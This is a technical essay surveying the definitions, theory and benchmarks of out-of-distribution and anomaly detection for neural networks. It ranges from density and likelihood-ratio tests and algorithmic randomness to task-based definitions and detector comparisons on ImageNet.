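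The diagnosis of model error depends on the claim that the two kinds of image never overlap, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede is untestable. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) presents a different test that works well with the same kinds of models, and concludes that the failure of likelihood tests is not clear proof that the models are badly calibrated.

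Li and colleagues found that fitting the reference data better often does not improve detection by low likelihood, which casts doubt on low likelihood as the right criterion. They fitted a Gaussian to a trained classifier's activations for each ImageNet class, then worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariances step by step with a trivial one. The likelihood of normal images fell, but detection of images from new classes improved at every step. With models trained on celebrity faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved as likelihoods rose, then got worse. A diffusion model, a more modern image generator, failed badly at distinguishing pictures of textures from its ImageNet training data, although it did reasonably well on pictures of plants and animals.

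These experiments don't rule out model error as the cause, since a model can fit the data very well and still have a small error in the wrong place. But when normal and foreign inputs do overlap, even an exact model can detect foreign inputs less well than an inaccurate one. Li and colleagues use normal data from a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign data from one centred at 2. A density rule with the exact model has an AUROC of about 86%, because it also flags unusually low values, which are even less likely to be foreign than values near 0. The AUROC rises to 92% if the model's centre moves towards minus infinity. The model then describes the normal data very badly, but the rule flags only high values.

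*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that earlier repairs, including likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity and typicality tests, all base the decision on one or a few summary numbers. Its method instead keeps the responses of all the nodes inside a model and compares whole batches. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies goodness-of-fit tests to a model's latent variables, the noise from which it generates images. Such a test can detect that 999 zeros and a 31.6 do not look like 1,000 draws from a bell curve, which a single density value cannot show. The problem seems to depend on the kind of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why it is uncommon in tables of measurements.

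### A change of coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that low density is an unreliable sign of an anomaly even when the model's densities are exactly right. Density is probability per unit volume, so describing the same inputs in different coordinates can change which ones have the lowest density.

Suppose a warehouse receives cubic boxes with sides of 1 to 3 feet, and the density of the side length *x* is *x*/4, so larger boxes are more common. One monitor records the side length of each box, a second records the area of a face, and a third records the volume. Each number determines the other two, so all three monitors have the same information.

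| Recorded quantity | Density of a 1-foot box | Density of a 3-foot box | 5% of boxes with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, *x* | 0.25 | 0.75 | Sides under 1.18 feet |
| Face area, *x*² | 0.125 | 0.125 | None, all boxes tie |
| Volume, *x*³ | 0.083 | 0.028 | Sides over 2.93 feet |

In general, if *z* = *f*(*x*) is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of *z* is *p*(*x*)/|*f*′(*x*)|. Where *f* stretches the axis, it spreads the same probability over a greater length, so the density drops. Converting side length to volume stretches the axis by a factor of 3 around a 1-foot box and by a factor of 27 around a 3-foot box, which is enough to reverse the order of their densities.

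A change of variable can produce a tie like the one in the second row for any density *p*(*x*). The cumulative distribution function *F*(*x*) is the probability of a value of at most *x*, and its slope at *x* is *p*(*x*). If a monitor records *F*(*x*) instead of *x*, the new density is *p*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = 1 everywhere. For the boxes, *F*(*x*) = (*x*² − 1)/8, which is the face area shifted and rescaled. With several dimensions, applying the same transformation to one coordinate at a time, each conditional on those before it, spreads the data evenly over a cube. A density threshold then cannot rank the inputs. The typicality test also fails, because the negative log of the new density equals the entropy for every input, so the test accepts them all.

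Le Lan and Dinh also show that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Given any continuous score that stays above some positive number, they construct new coordinates in which the density of every input equals its score. The construction only needs to stretch or compress one coordinate.

In two or more dimensions, this can happen even when the overall distribution is fixed, for example by requiring the new coordinates to follow a standard Gaussian, as many generative models do with their latent variables. Le Lan and Dinh first spread the data evenly, then rotate a small region so that two chosen points change places, with the rotation fading to nothing at the region's edge. Undoing the first step restores the original distribution, but the two points have swapped densities. An anomaly can therefore take the density of a normal input, and vice versa.

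They also give an example with ordinary pixel values, in which an image consists almost entirely of very dark pixels, with a few white ones and a few of one shade of dark grey. The very dark pixels are far more common than the white ones, but they are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour space, so the two groups have the same density. The grey has a tenth of that density. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density threshold flags only the grey ones.

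The argument relies on a principle stated explicitly by Le Lan and Dinh that, with unlimited data, whether an object is an anomaly should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the monitor receives. This principle is hard to reject for the boxes, because describing a box by its volume does not make it more suspicious.

### Choosing a reference measure

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a change of coordinates cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one, so the density rule still works if anomalies lie where normal inputs never occur. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere, and that practical density models spread some probability over the whole input space.

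A more general reply is to fix how the monitor measures the size of a region, which is called choosing a *reference measure* or base measure. For the boxes, the engineer could decide that equal ranges of side length count as equal in size. A 3-foot box then has three times the density of a 1-foot box, even if the monitor records volumes, because it converts them back to side lengths before measuring size. Dividing the density by that of some background distribution has the same effect, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels.

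This removes the ambiguity, but the definition now depends heavily on the reference measure. An engineer who measures density per unit of volume will flag the largest boxes, while one who measures it per unit of side length will flag the smallest. Both have a perfect model of the same boxes, so more data will not settle the disagreement. Setting a density threshold on images involves the same kind of choice, which engineers usually make by default when they measure density per unit of pixel brightness. Le Lan and Dinh complain that users of these methods rarely justify their choice of representation.

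Using the probabilities of groups avoids the problem with coordinates, but the engineer still has to choose the groups, as with the coin. Li and colleagues imagine reference data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A monitor that flags breeds below 1% will flag every dog and pass every cat. If the groups are "dog", "cat" and "anything else", the monitor will pass dogs and cats and flag a horse. Le Lan and Dinh point out that dividing text into words or word fragments affects its probabilities similarly. Li and colleagues conclude that the right grouping depends on what the user means by out-of-distribution, and add that it may be hard to specify even when the user knows what they mean.

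## Why an anomaly needs an alternative

All sequences of 1,000 fair coin tosses are equally probable, but 1,000 heads in a row stands out if we group the sequences by their number of heads. This doesn't explain why we should group them that way and not another. A natural answer is that 1,000 heads, unlike an ordinary mixed sequence, suggests another way the sequence could have arisen, such as a coin with heads on both sides.

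### Horwich's account of surprise

In 1982, the philosopher Paul Horwich turned this idea into an account of surprise, which Baras (2019) quotes and criticises in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* According to Horwich, an improbable event is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the assumptions that made it seem improbable. This happens when some alternative assumption, implausible at first, would have made the event likely.

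Suppose one coin in a trillion has two heads, and a coin picked at random lands heads 1,000 times in a row. A two-headed coin always does this, and a fair coin does it with probability about 10^−301. Before the tosses, the odds that the coin has two heads are 1 to 10^12. The tosses multiply those odds by about 10^301, which makes them about 10^289 to 1.

The calculation only works if somebody has thought of the two-headed coin. Arbital's *Strictly confused*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes a coin that produces TTHHTTHH and so on. If nobody thinks of alternating pairs, the sequence gives no reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

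Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)*, objects that Horwich's account misses important features of surprise. Baras illustrates the objection with an oracle who guarantees that a die is fair before it lands on five ten times in a row. The guarantee leaves no alternative, so the fives are not surprising on Horwich's account, but most people would be more surprised than ever. Baras replies that they would feel surprise but should still conclude that the fives were a coincidence. Only the evidence matters for a monitor, not the feeling. Smith (2017), in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, denies that even a long run of heads is surprising. Smith argues elsewhere that if the evidence is that the coins are fair, all sequences of 100 tosses are equally normal, because none needs more explanation than another.

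Baras's own objection matters more for monitors. Ten fives in a row suggest that a die is weighted, unlike a sequence such as 1642346124. The sequence 3535353535 also seems to need an explanation, but no weighting of the die would produce it. We could explain it by imagining a magician who controls the die and likes this pattern. But we could also imagine a magician who likes 1642346124, and by that reasoning every sequence would be surprising. The account therefore has to restrict which alternatives count, and Baras doubts that any restriction works.

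Horwich himself restricts the alternatives to those whose initial probability is not negligible. Baras objects that Bayes' theorem alone then accounts for the change in belief. If an alternative has an initial probability of 1% and gives the event a probability of 90%, and the event's overall probability is 1%, the event raises the alternative's probability to 90%. Surprise adds nothing to this calculation. That is a problem for philosophers who want surprise to be an independent reason for belief, but an engineer doesn't need it to be one.

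There are about 60 million possible sequences of ten die rolls. If a magician who controls the die is equally likely to favour any of them, the probability of 1642346124 is about 1 in 60 million, the same as with a fair die. By Bayes' theorem, the sequence is then no evidence for a magician unless magicians are more likely to favour some sequences than others.

### The likelihood ratio

In statistics, the standard way to compare two explanations of an input *x* is the *likelihood ratio* *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), where *P* is the reference distribution and *Q* is the alternative. A likelihood ratio test flags *x* if the ratio reaches some threshold. The ratio is also the factor by which *x* multiplies the odds of the alternative, so it measures how informative a single input is.

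Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when both distributions are known, no test with the same or a lower false alarm rate has a higher detection rate than this one. This result is called the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company's messages fall into four kinds, and its engineers worry about either a phishing campaign or a faulty import tool.

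| Kind of message | Normal | Phishing | Faulty import | Phishing ÷ normal | Import ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90% | 30% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Shortened link | 5% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 1 |
| Garbled text | 4% | 8% | 50% | 2 | 12.5 |
| Blank | 1% | 2% | 10% | 2 | 10 |

If the engineers can accept a false alarm rate of 5%, the best test for phishing flags messages with shortened links and detects 60% of phishing messages. Each percentage point of false alarms from flagging these links adds 12 points to the detection rate, compared with only 2 points from flagging garbled or blank messages. A monitor that flags the least probable kinds of message would reach the 5% limit by flagging garbled and blank ones, and would detect 10% of phishing messages.

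For the faulty import tool, the results are reversed. Flagging garbled and blank messages is the best test and detects 60% of the tool's messages. The link test flags 5% of the tool's messages and 5% of normal ones, so an alarm from it is no evidence of a faulty import.

A test tuned to the wrong alternative can do worse than chance. In the earlier example, normal values follow a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign values follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the best test flags values above 1.64 and detects 64% of foreign values. If the foreign values are centred at −2 instead, the same test detects about 0.01% of them. Flagging everything more than 1.96 from 0 detects 52% in both cases, so covering the second alternative lowers detection of the first by 12 percentage points.

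Image researchers have tried several alternatives. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath list likelihood ratios that compare the model of normal images with a model of perturbed training images, a model of images in general, or a general-purpose image compressor. They conclude that the best choice depends on which foreign images one wants to detect. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the classifier features that best detected one collection of foreign images did worse on others.

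The lemma also explains how an inaccurate model can detect foreign inputs better than an exact one. If a model's errors happen to make its density proportional to *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), flagging low densities is the same as the likelihood ratio test for *Q*. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that they knew its exact density. They then trained a second Glow for only 50 epochs on 40,000 samples from the first. The exact density had an AUROC of 96% at detecting photographs of celebrities, while the second model had 98%.

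### No score detects every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that, under a mild assumption, every score has alternatives it cannot detect. An engineer who cannot name an alternative therefore cannot fall back on a score that works reasonably well against every possible alternative.

A monitor that counts heads shows how the proof works. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and then sorts the results so that all the heads come first. Sorting doesn't change the number of heads, so at every threshold the monitor flags sorted sequences exactly as often as unsorted ones. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, although anyone can tell the sequences apart at a glance.

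The theorem assumes that different inputs share a score often enough to matter. We can then make some of these inputs more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. The new distribution differs from the reference distribution, but the score distinguishes them no better than random guessing. This remains true even if the engineer knows the reference distribution exactly.

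The assumption excludes scores that give every input its own value, but a simpler argument applies to any monitor with a fixed threshold. If the monitor flags 1% of normal inputs, removing those inputs leaves a different distribution that never triggers an alarm. This distribution is almost identical to the reference distribution, and few engineers would mind if the monitor missed it. The theorem shows that undetectable alternatives exist, but those alternatives may not matter.

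A monitor can still detect a restricted family of alternatives well. For example, a low-density rule with a perfect model catches every foreign input that never occurs among normal ones. Zhang and colleagues show that every test must sometimes err if foreign and normal inputs overlap, although the errors could be rare. Their theorem concerns decisions about one input at a time, so it doesn't rule out detecting the difference from a large batch.

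### Learning from normal inputs alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask instead whether an algorithm that trains only on normal data can approach the best available rule as the data grow. The algorithm chooses from a fixed set of rules, such as those a network of a certain size can represent. It must succeed for every pair of normal and foreign distributions in some family, whatever share of the inputs is foreign.

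If the family contains every possible pair, no algorithm succeeds unless all the available rules flag exactly the same inputs. This is because normal and foreign inputs can overlap. Suppose one kind of input makes up 10% of normal inputs and 30% of foreign ones. If 1% of all inputs are foreign, flagging this kind causes false alarms on 9.9% of all inputs, while passing it causes misses on only 0.3%, so the monitor should pass it. If half of all inputs are foreign, flagging it causes false alarms on 5% and passing it causes misses on 15%, so the monitor should flag it. The training data contain only normal inputs and are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart, however much data it gets.

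The theorem on overlap assumes that some of the rules come arbitrarily close to making no mistakes on normal inputs, and that some come arbitrarily close to catching all foreign ones. With only one normal class, "flag nothing" and "flag everything" satisfy this assumption. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection may sometimes be learnable even if normal and foreign inputs overlap, when several normal classes also overlap with one another, because no rule can then classify all normal inputs correctly.

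Learning can fail even when normal and foreign inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that it fails over the family of all non-overlapping pairs if each input has at least one rule that flags it, there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept, and the rules' *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of flags, and it is usually finite for a network of fixed size.

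The theorem does not apply if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a large enough fully connected network can learn to detect foreign inputs that never overlap with normal ones. The number of possible digital images of a given size is finite, but for CIFAR-10's size it is 256^3072, or about 10^7398, so the result may be of little practical help.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that an algorithm cannot learn to detect foreign inputs if it can assume only that they never overlap with normal ones. This holds even if the algorithm can use any rule and the amount of data it needs can depend on the distributions. After any finite number of samples, the gaps between the samples could contain either foreign inputs or normal ones that have not yet appeared.

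Learning becomes possible if all foreign inputs are at least a distance τ from the normal ones. An algorithm can then accept every input closer than τ to a training sample and flag the rest. It never misses a foreign input, because none can be that close to a normal one, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the samples fill the normal region. If that region also has a limited diameter, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many samples are enough. They have similar results for non-overlapping distributions where either the normal or the foreign density is suitably smooth.

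Fang and colleagues also find that, under suitable conditions, detection is learnable when a minimum distance separates foreign inputs from normal ones. They think this describes tasks such as telling CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits, but they call the question open for foreign images that resemble the normal ones. All these positive results depend on an assumption about where foreign inputs can occur, so the engineer still has to specify something about the alternative, though much less than *Q*(*x*) for every *x*.

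### Many alternatives at once

An engineer with several alternatives can average them into one. If each of 1,000 alternatives gets a weight of 1/1,000, the average gives an input at least a thousandth of the probability that any one of them gives it. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1,000 times smaller than with the right alternative, a loss of about 10 bits (factors of 2). For the two-headed coin, the ratio would fall from 2^1000 to no less than 2^990.

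*Algorithmic randomness*, a theory that Andrey Kolmogorov, Per Martin-Löf and others developed in the 1960s, extends the list to every alternative that a computer program can specify. It does this by measuring the length of descriptions. An efficient code for the reference distribution uses about −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits for an input with probability *P*(*x*), so an input with a probability of 1/8 gets 3 bits. If an input has a description *k* bits shorter than this, it is anomalous by *k* bits. The technical name for *k* is the *randomness deficiency*:

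*k* = −log₂ *P*(*x*) − *K*(*x*)

The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. No program can be the beginning of another, and programs can use the reference distribution without its description counting toward their length.

For 1,000 fair tosses, −log₂ *P*(*x*) is 1,000 bits for every sequence. The Python expression `'H'*1000` produces 1,000 heads. With an end marker, it is nine characters long, or 72 bits at 8 bits per character, so the sequence is anomalous by at least 928 bits. The alternating pairs, `'TTHH'*250`, take 88 bits and are anomalous by at least 912, even if nobody thought of that pattern beforehand. Most mixed sequences have no description much shorter than a list of all 1,000 tosses, so they are anomalous by close to zero bits.

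An input drawn from *P* has a probability of at most 2^−*k* of being anomalous by *k* bits or more. This follows from Kraft's inequality. The values 2^−*K*(*x*) sum to at most 1 over all inputs because no program is the beginning of another. An input that is anomalous by at least *k* bits has *P*(*x*) ≤ 2^−*k* × 2^−*K*(*x*), so summing over all such inputs gives a total probability of at most 2^−*k*. A monitor that flags inputs at 10 bits or more therefore has a false alarm rate below 0.1%. For 1,000 heads, the bound is less than 1 in 10^279.

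This definition avoids the problem of looking for any difference at all by dividing the error budget unequally among the possible descriptions. A description's share halves with every extra bit of length. The same rule restricts the alternatives in the way Baras was looking for. A magician who likes 1,000 rolls of alternating threes and fives has a short description, but describing one who likes a particular patternless sequence means writing out the whole sequence.

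The definition is closely related to the likelihood ratio. If we treat 2^−*K*(*x*) as the probability of *x* under one very broad alternative, the deficiency is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For any specific alternative *Q* that a program can compute,

*k* ≥ log₂(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)) − *K*(*Q*) − *c*,

where *K*(*Q*) is the length of a program for *Q*, and *c* depends only on the programming language. A test based on *k* is called *universal*, because it comes within a fixed number of bits of the best test for each alternative. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. If *Q* always produces one particular patternless sequence, *K*(*Q*) is about as large as the likelihood ratio's logarithm, and the universal test passes the sequence.

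The definition also counts as anomalous the uniformly coloured images to which Glow assigned its highest likelihood. That likelihood, 0.589 bits per dimension, corresponds to about 1,800 bits for the whole image. A Python expression that repeats one colour 1,024 times takes about 150 bits, so the image is anomalous by more than 1,600 bits. Changing coordinates, such as recording a box's volume instead of its side, makes little difference. Digital inputs have actual probabilities rather than densities, so their probabilities stay the same, and the length of the shortest description changes by no more than the length of a conversion program.

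### The price of generality

No program can compute *K*(*x*) for every input. To confirm that a description of *x* is the shortest, we would have to check what every shorter program prints, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. A monitor can prove that an input is anomalous by finding a short description, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the input is normal.

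A practical monitor can use the length of the compressed input in place of *K*(*x*). The 2^−*k* bound still holds for any fixed compressor whose output marks its own end, but the monitor then detects only the regularities that the compressor uses. The bound applies only to inputs drawn from *P*. If the engineer uses a model of *P* that does not capture a regularity in real inputs, such as a long signature repeated in every email, normal inputs can score highly.

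The score also depends on the language used for the description. Ten rolls of a die correspond to about 26 bits, but '5'*10 with an end marker takes 56 bits in Python, so this description does not make ten fives anomalous. A language with a one-character command for repetition would describe them in fewer bits. Someone could also design a language in which a single bit prints one particular mixed sequence of 1,000 coin tosses, and that sequence would then be anomalous by 999 bits. Scores in any two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This difference is small for an input with millions of bits, but it can determine whether a short message counts as anomalous.

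The same fixed overhead can hide a pattern that a specialised test would find easily. A sequence with 400 heads in 1,000 tosses can be described by stating the number of heads, which takes 10 bits, and then which of the sequences with 400 heads it is, which takes about 966. This saves 24 bits compared with listing every toss, but the Python code to decode the description would take far more than that. A monitor that counts heads would easily catch this sequence. With 100,000 tosses and 40% heads, the saving grows to about 2,900 bits, which is enough to offset the length of the code.

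An input can also have a short description and be harmless. A photograph taken with the lens cap on is entirely black, and an email from someone with a stuck key may contain the letter "a" 5,000 times. Both would get very high scores. Baras and Na'aman argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that a fact merits surprise only if it is both unexpected and significant to the person concerned. Nobody expects the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, but it isn't surprising. The length of a description has no connection to significance in this sense. The universal test would flag the black photograph but probably pass "Who won last month's election?", an ordinary question with no unusually short description, even when the model's answer is out of date.

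## Definitions tied to the task

Unlike the universal test, other definitions depend on the network's task and count as anomalies only the departures that matter for it.

Suppose a network trained on sharp, ordinary photographs classifies images as cats or trucks. It receives five new images. The table shows the network's answers and which images a perfect monitor would flag under each of five definitions of anomaly. The stated domain is "sharp photographs of cats or trucks".

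| Image | Network's answer | New class | Near-zero joint density | Cannot or should not generalise | Outside stated domain | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon cat | cat | pass | flag | pass | flag | pass |
| Blurred cat | truck | pass | flag | unclear | flag | flag |
| Dog | cat | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Truck lying on its roof | truck | pass | flag | pass | pass | pass |
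| Ordinary cat | truck | pass | pass | pass | pass | flag |

All five definitions flag the dog, and they agree about nothing else.

### New classes

The semantic-shift definition, which most research on OOD detection uses, counts an input as anomalous only if its class is new. It suits a classifier that is meant to handle drawings and blurred images. The network misclassifies every input that this definition flags, because the correct class is not among its outputs. But the definition doesn't flag the blurred cat or the ordinary cat, both of which the network misclassifies as trucks.

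The definition is too strong for tasks meant to detect differences in appearance. A forged painting has the same subject as the original, and a scratched machine part is still the same kind of part. Yang and colleagues classify such cases separately as *sensory* anomaly detection, which looks for covariate shift. A language model that answers questions has no fixed list of classes, so the definition hardly applies to it.

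Whether a class is new also depends on how broadly we define the old ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, consider a classifier that has learned to separate dogs from vehicles. It could equally be described as separating animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an unfamiliar kind of animal rather than a new class. Similarly, our network is right to label the dog "cat" if "cat" is shorthand for "animal". The training images can't show which meaning is intended, because the only animals in them are cats.

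The same difficulty arises when researchers build test collections. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted images that differed from the normal ones only in class, as far as possible. They took the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal and looked for new ones in the larger ImageNet-21K, whose images were gathered in the same way. They had to discard "frozen dessert", which includes the normal class "ice cream", and "viola", which people can hardly tell from "violin" in a photograph. They dropped all living things because the label hierarchy omitted relations such as cattle being herbivores. After 26 hours of selection and review by hand, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

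### Near-zero joint density

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues formally define out-of-distribution data using pairs of an input *x* and its correct label *y*. A distribution *Q* is out-of-distribution relative to *P* if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region of pairs contains more than a share δ of *Q* but less than any positive share ε of *P*. The region's share of *P* must then be zero, so practically all of *Q* lies where *P* has no probability. Their examples are a picture of a car given to an animal classifier, and a sentence unrelated to films given to a network that rates film reviews.

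This definition is for distributions, but Zhang and colleagues also apply the idea to single samples with an arbitrarily small density. Taken literally, it then covers the cartoon cat. If the reference distribution contains only photographs, a cartoon paired with the label "cat" has a density of zero. The overturned truck does too if no reference truck is upside down. But Zhang and colleagues treat images with a changed style or added blur as normal, and say that a blurry dog should still be recognised as a dog. Their formal definition is therefore weaker than the one they use in their experiments, unless the engineer chooses a reference distribution broad enough to include drawings and blur.

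Including the label lets the definition cover familiar inputs whose right answers have changed. For example, "Who won last month's election?" is an ordinary question in January 2024, but its right answer then was not the right answer at any time in the reference data. The pair of question and answer is therefore new, but the monitor receives only the question.

Zhang and colleagues also state what a detector should minimise, the *open space risk*:

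*R* = *A*_Q / (*A*_Q + *A*_P)

Here *A*_Q and *A*_P are the shares of foreign and normal inputs that the detector accepts. A detector can reach zero risk by accepting one narrow kind of normal photograph and flagging everything else, but its false alarm rate is then near 100%. Zhang and colleagues say that practitioners also have to consider the network's task, and they compare detectors by AUROC rather than by risk.

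### Inputs the network cannot or should not handle

Yang and colleagues' survey gives a second definition, which covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For an ordinary image classifier, they expect these to be inputs from new classes. For an agent trained to play a game in one environment, the definition covers inputs from any other environment. It also fits their exception for medical imaging, where a blurred X-ray is an anomaly for a diagnostic tool, although a blurred photograph of a cat is normal for a photo album.

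The definition combines a fact about the network (what it cannot do) with a decision by its designers (what it should not attempt). The blurred cat fits only the first part, because the network fails on it even though the designers want it to handle blur.

"Cannot" also has no sharp boundary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing amounts. A network that classified 93.7% of the originals correctly got 80.4% right at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. One could call a set of images out-of-distribution when accuracy on it drops below a chosen limit. The images at factor 2 would then be normal under a limit of 80% but out-of-distribution under a limit of 85%. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition unambiguous once the limit is chosen, but it applies to a whole set,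 so it doesn't separate the images at factor 2 that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.

### A stated operating domain

An engineer can avoid some of this vagueness by listing in advance the conditions under which the network is supposed to work. Developers of self-driving cars call such a list an *operational design domain*. It might include dry roads, daylight and speeds up to 60 km/h. Any input from outside these conditions is then an anomaly.

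The monitor can check several of these conditions with a clock, a rain sensor and a speedometer, without relying on the network. Other conditions are harder to check. Checking "contains a cat or a truck" requires a program that recognises everything else as neither, which is the original problem. For a language model, the domain "questions about events before 2024" excludes the question about last month's election, but the monitor has to determine which events a question is about.

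A definition based on a domain can be too weak, because the network may work well outside the limits within which the engineers have promised good performance. If it rains on a third of days, a car restricted to dry roads raises an alarm on every one of those days, even if it drives well in drizzle. The cartoon cat is a similar case. The definition can also be too strong, since it doesn't flag the ordinary cat that the network misclassifies as a truck.

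### Wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real purpose is to stop wrong answers, so it should count exactly those as anomalies. They define the *scope* of a network *f* as the set of inputs it gets right:

*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

where Ω(*x*) is the right answer. Everything outside this set is *out-of-model-scope*. The definition flags the blurred cat, the dog and the ordinary cat, and passes the cartoon and the overturned truck. Because it refers to one particular network, retraining can change which inputs are anomalies.

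Since Ω(*x*) is unknown when the input arrives, Guérin and colleagues use the definition to evaluate monitors afterwards, on images with known labels. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every foreign image and no normal one, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. They tested it on 27 foreign collections, with two networks for each. In the 18 experiments with new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, and the results were worse for images with added blur or brightness and for images altered by an attacker. The detector missed the errors that the network made on normal test images.

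The share of a network's errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common images from new classes are. Suppose a network classifies 93.7% of normal images correctly, and half of a stream of 20,000 images belongs to new classes. The network misclassifies all 10,000 images from new classes and 630 normal ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images belong to new classes, the network makes 100 errors on those and about 624 on the rest, so the same detector catches 14%.

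Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on which of the two definitions was used. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags activations that fall outside boxes drawn around the training data, caught the largest share of the network's errors but was not the best at catching foreign images. When they drew the boxes without the training images that the network had misclassified, the average share of errors caught across all the experiments rose from 75% to 77%. For one network these were only 127 of 50,000 images, but they were often outliers that stretched the boxes.

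This definition has its own drawbacks. A network that makes mistakes on 6% of its normal inputs will have anomalies at that rate even if nothing has changed, so their presence doesn't indicate distribution shift. The definition also excludes inputs that the network classifies correctly by luck. If our network calls every drawing a cat, it classifies the cartoon cat correctly, so the cartoon doesn't count as an anomaly, even though the network would misclassify a cartoon truck.

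### Which kind of shift detectors notice

A detector computes the same score whichever definition its user has in mind. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used their collection to find out which kind of shift the scores reflect. They tested nine detectors on 13 network architectures, with the early score based on the highest class probability as a baseline.

One experiment compared ImageNet-OOD, where the classes are new, with ImageNet-R, where familiar classes appear in new styles (a covariate shift). It divided each collection into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest normal image, measured by a separate network that had not trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, the newer detectors responded more strongly to the new styles than to the new classes. Slightly enlarging a picture of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved the picture's score down the ranking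 of ImageNet-OOD images by 38% for ViM and 40% for ReAct, two of the newer detectors. The detectors responded strongly to covariate shift even when the classifier had random weights and had learned nothing about any class.

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 experiments show the effect on false alarms. They measured how well detectors separated ImageNet's classes from similar-looking new ones, then repeated the test with corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the old classes added to the normal set. The AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. For the detector that uses the highest class probability as its score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which sorts images into broad groups before choosing a class, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

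Under the new-class definition, these extra alarms are false. But the network's accuracy on the normal images fell from 76% to 54% when the set included the shifted ones. Many of the alarms may therefore have been for images the network misclassified, and a user who cares about errors would want to keep those alarms.

The two definitions conflict over ordinary images too. On ImageNet-OOD, the newer detectors were only slightly better than the baseline at finding new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced the newer detectors' advantage on older benchmarks to normal images that the classifier gets wrong. The baseline tends to flag these images because the classifier is unsure about them, while the newer detectors let more of them pass. Letting them pass means fewer false alarms if anomalies are new classes, but more missed errors if anomalies are wrong answers. This difference helps explain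 why several studies of error detection found no newer detector that beat the baseline.

### Uncertainty and distance measure something else

Most detectors use a classifier trained only on normal data, and score either its uncertainty about the input's label or the distance of the input's activations from those of the training data. Li and colleagues make the more general objection that neither score is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and that no adjustment can make it one.

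The dog illustrates the problem. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to tell apart with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. As an anomaly score they used the *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

*d*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)

Here *e*(*x*) is the list of activations just before the output, μ_c is their average for class *c*, and Σ is their covariance, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where normal activations vary a lot. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

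To measure such overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues gave a detector information that no real monitor would have. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, collected their activations for normal and foreign images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two. They tested this "oracle" on new images from the same collections, and it still made mistakes on the harder ones. Even with a much larger network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect.

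Li and colleagues overstate slightly when they call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the activations. A curved boundary can separate points that a flat one cannot, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, so overlap accounts for only part of their errors.

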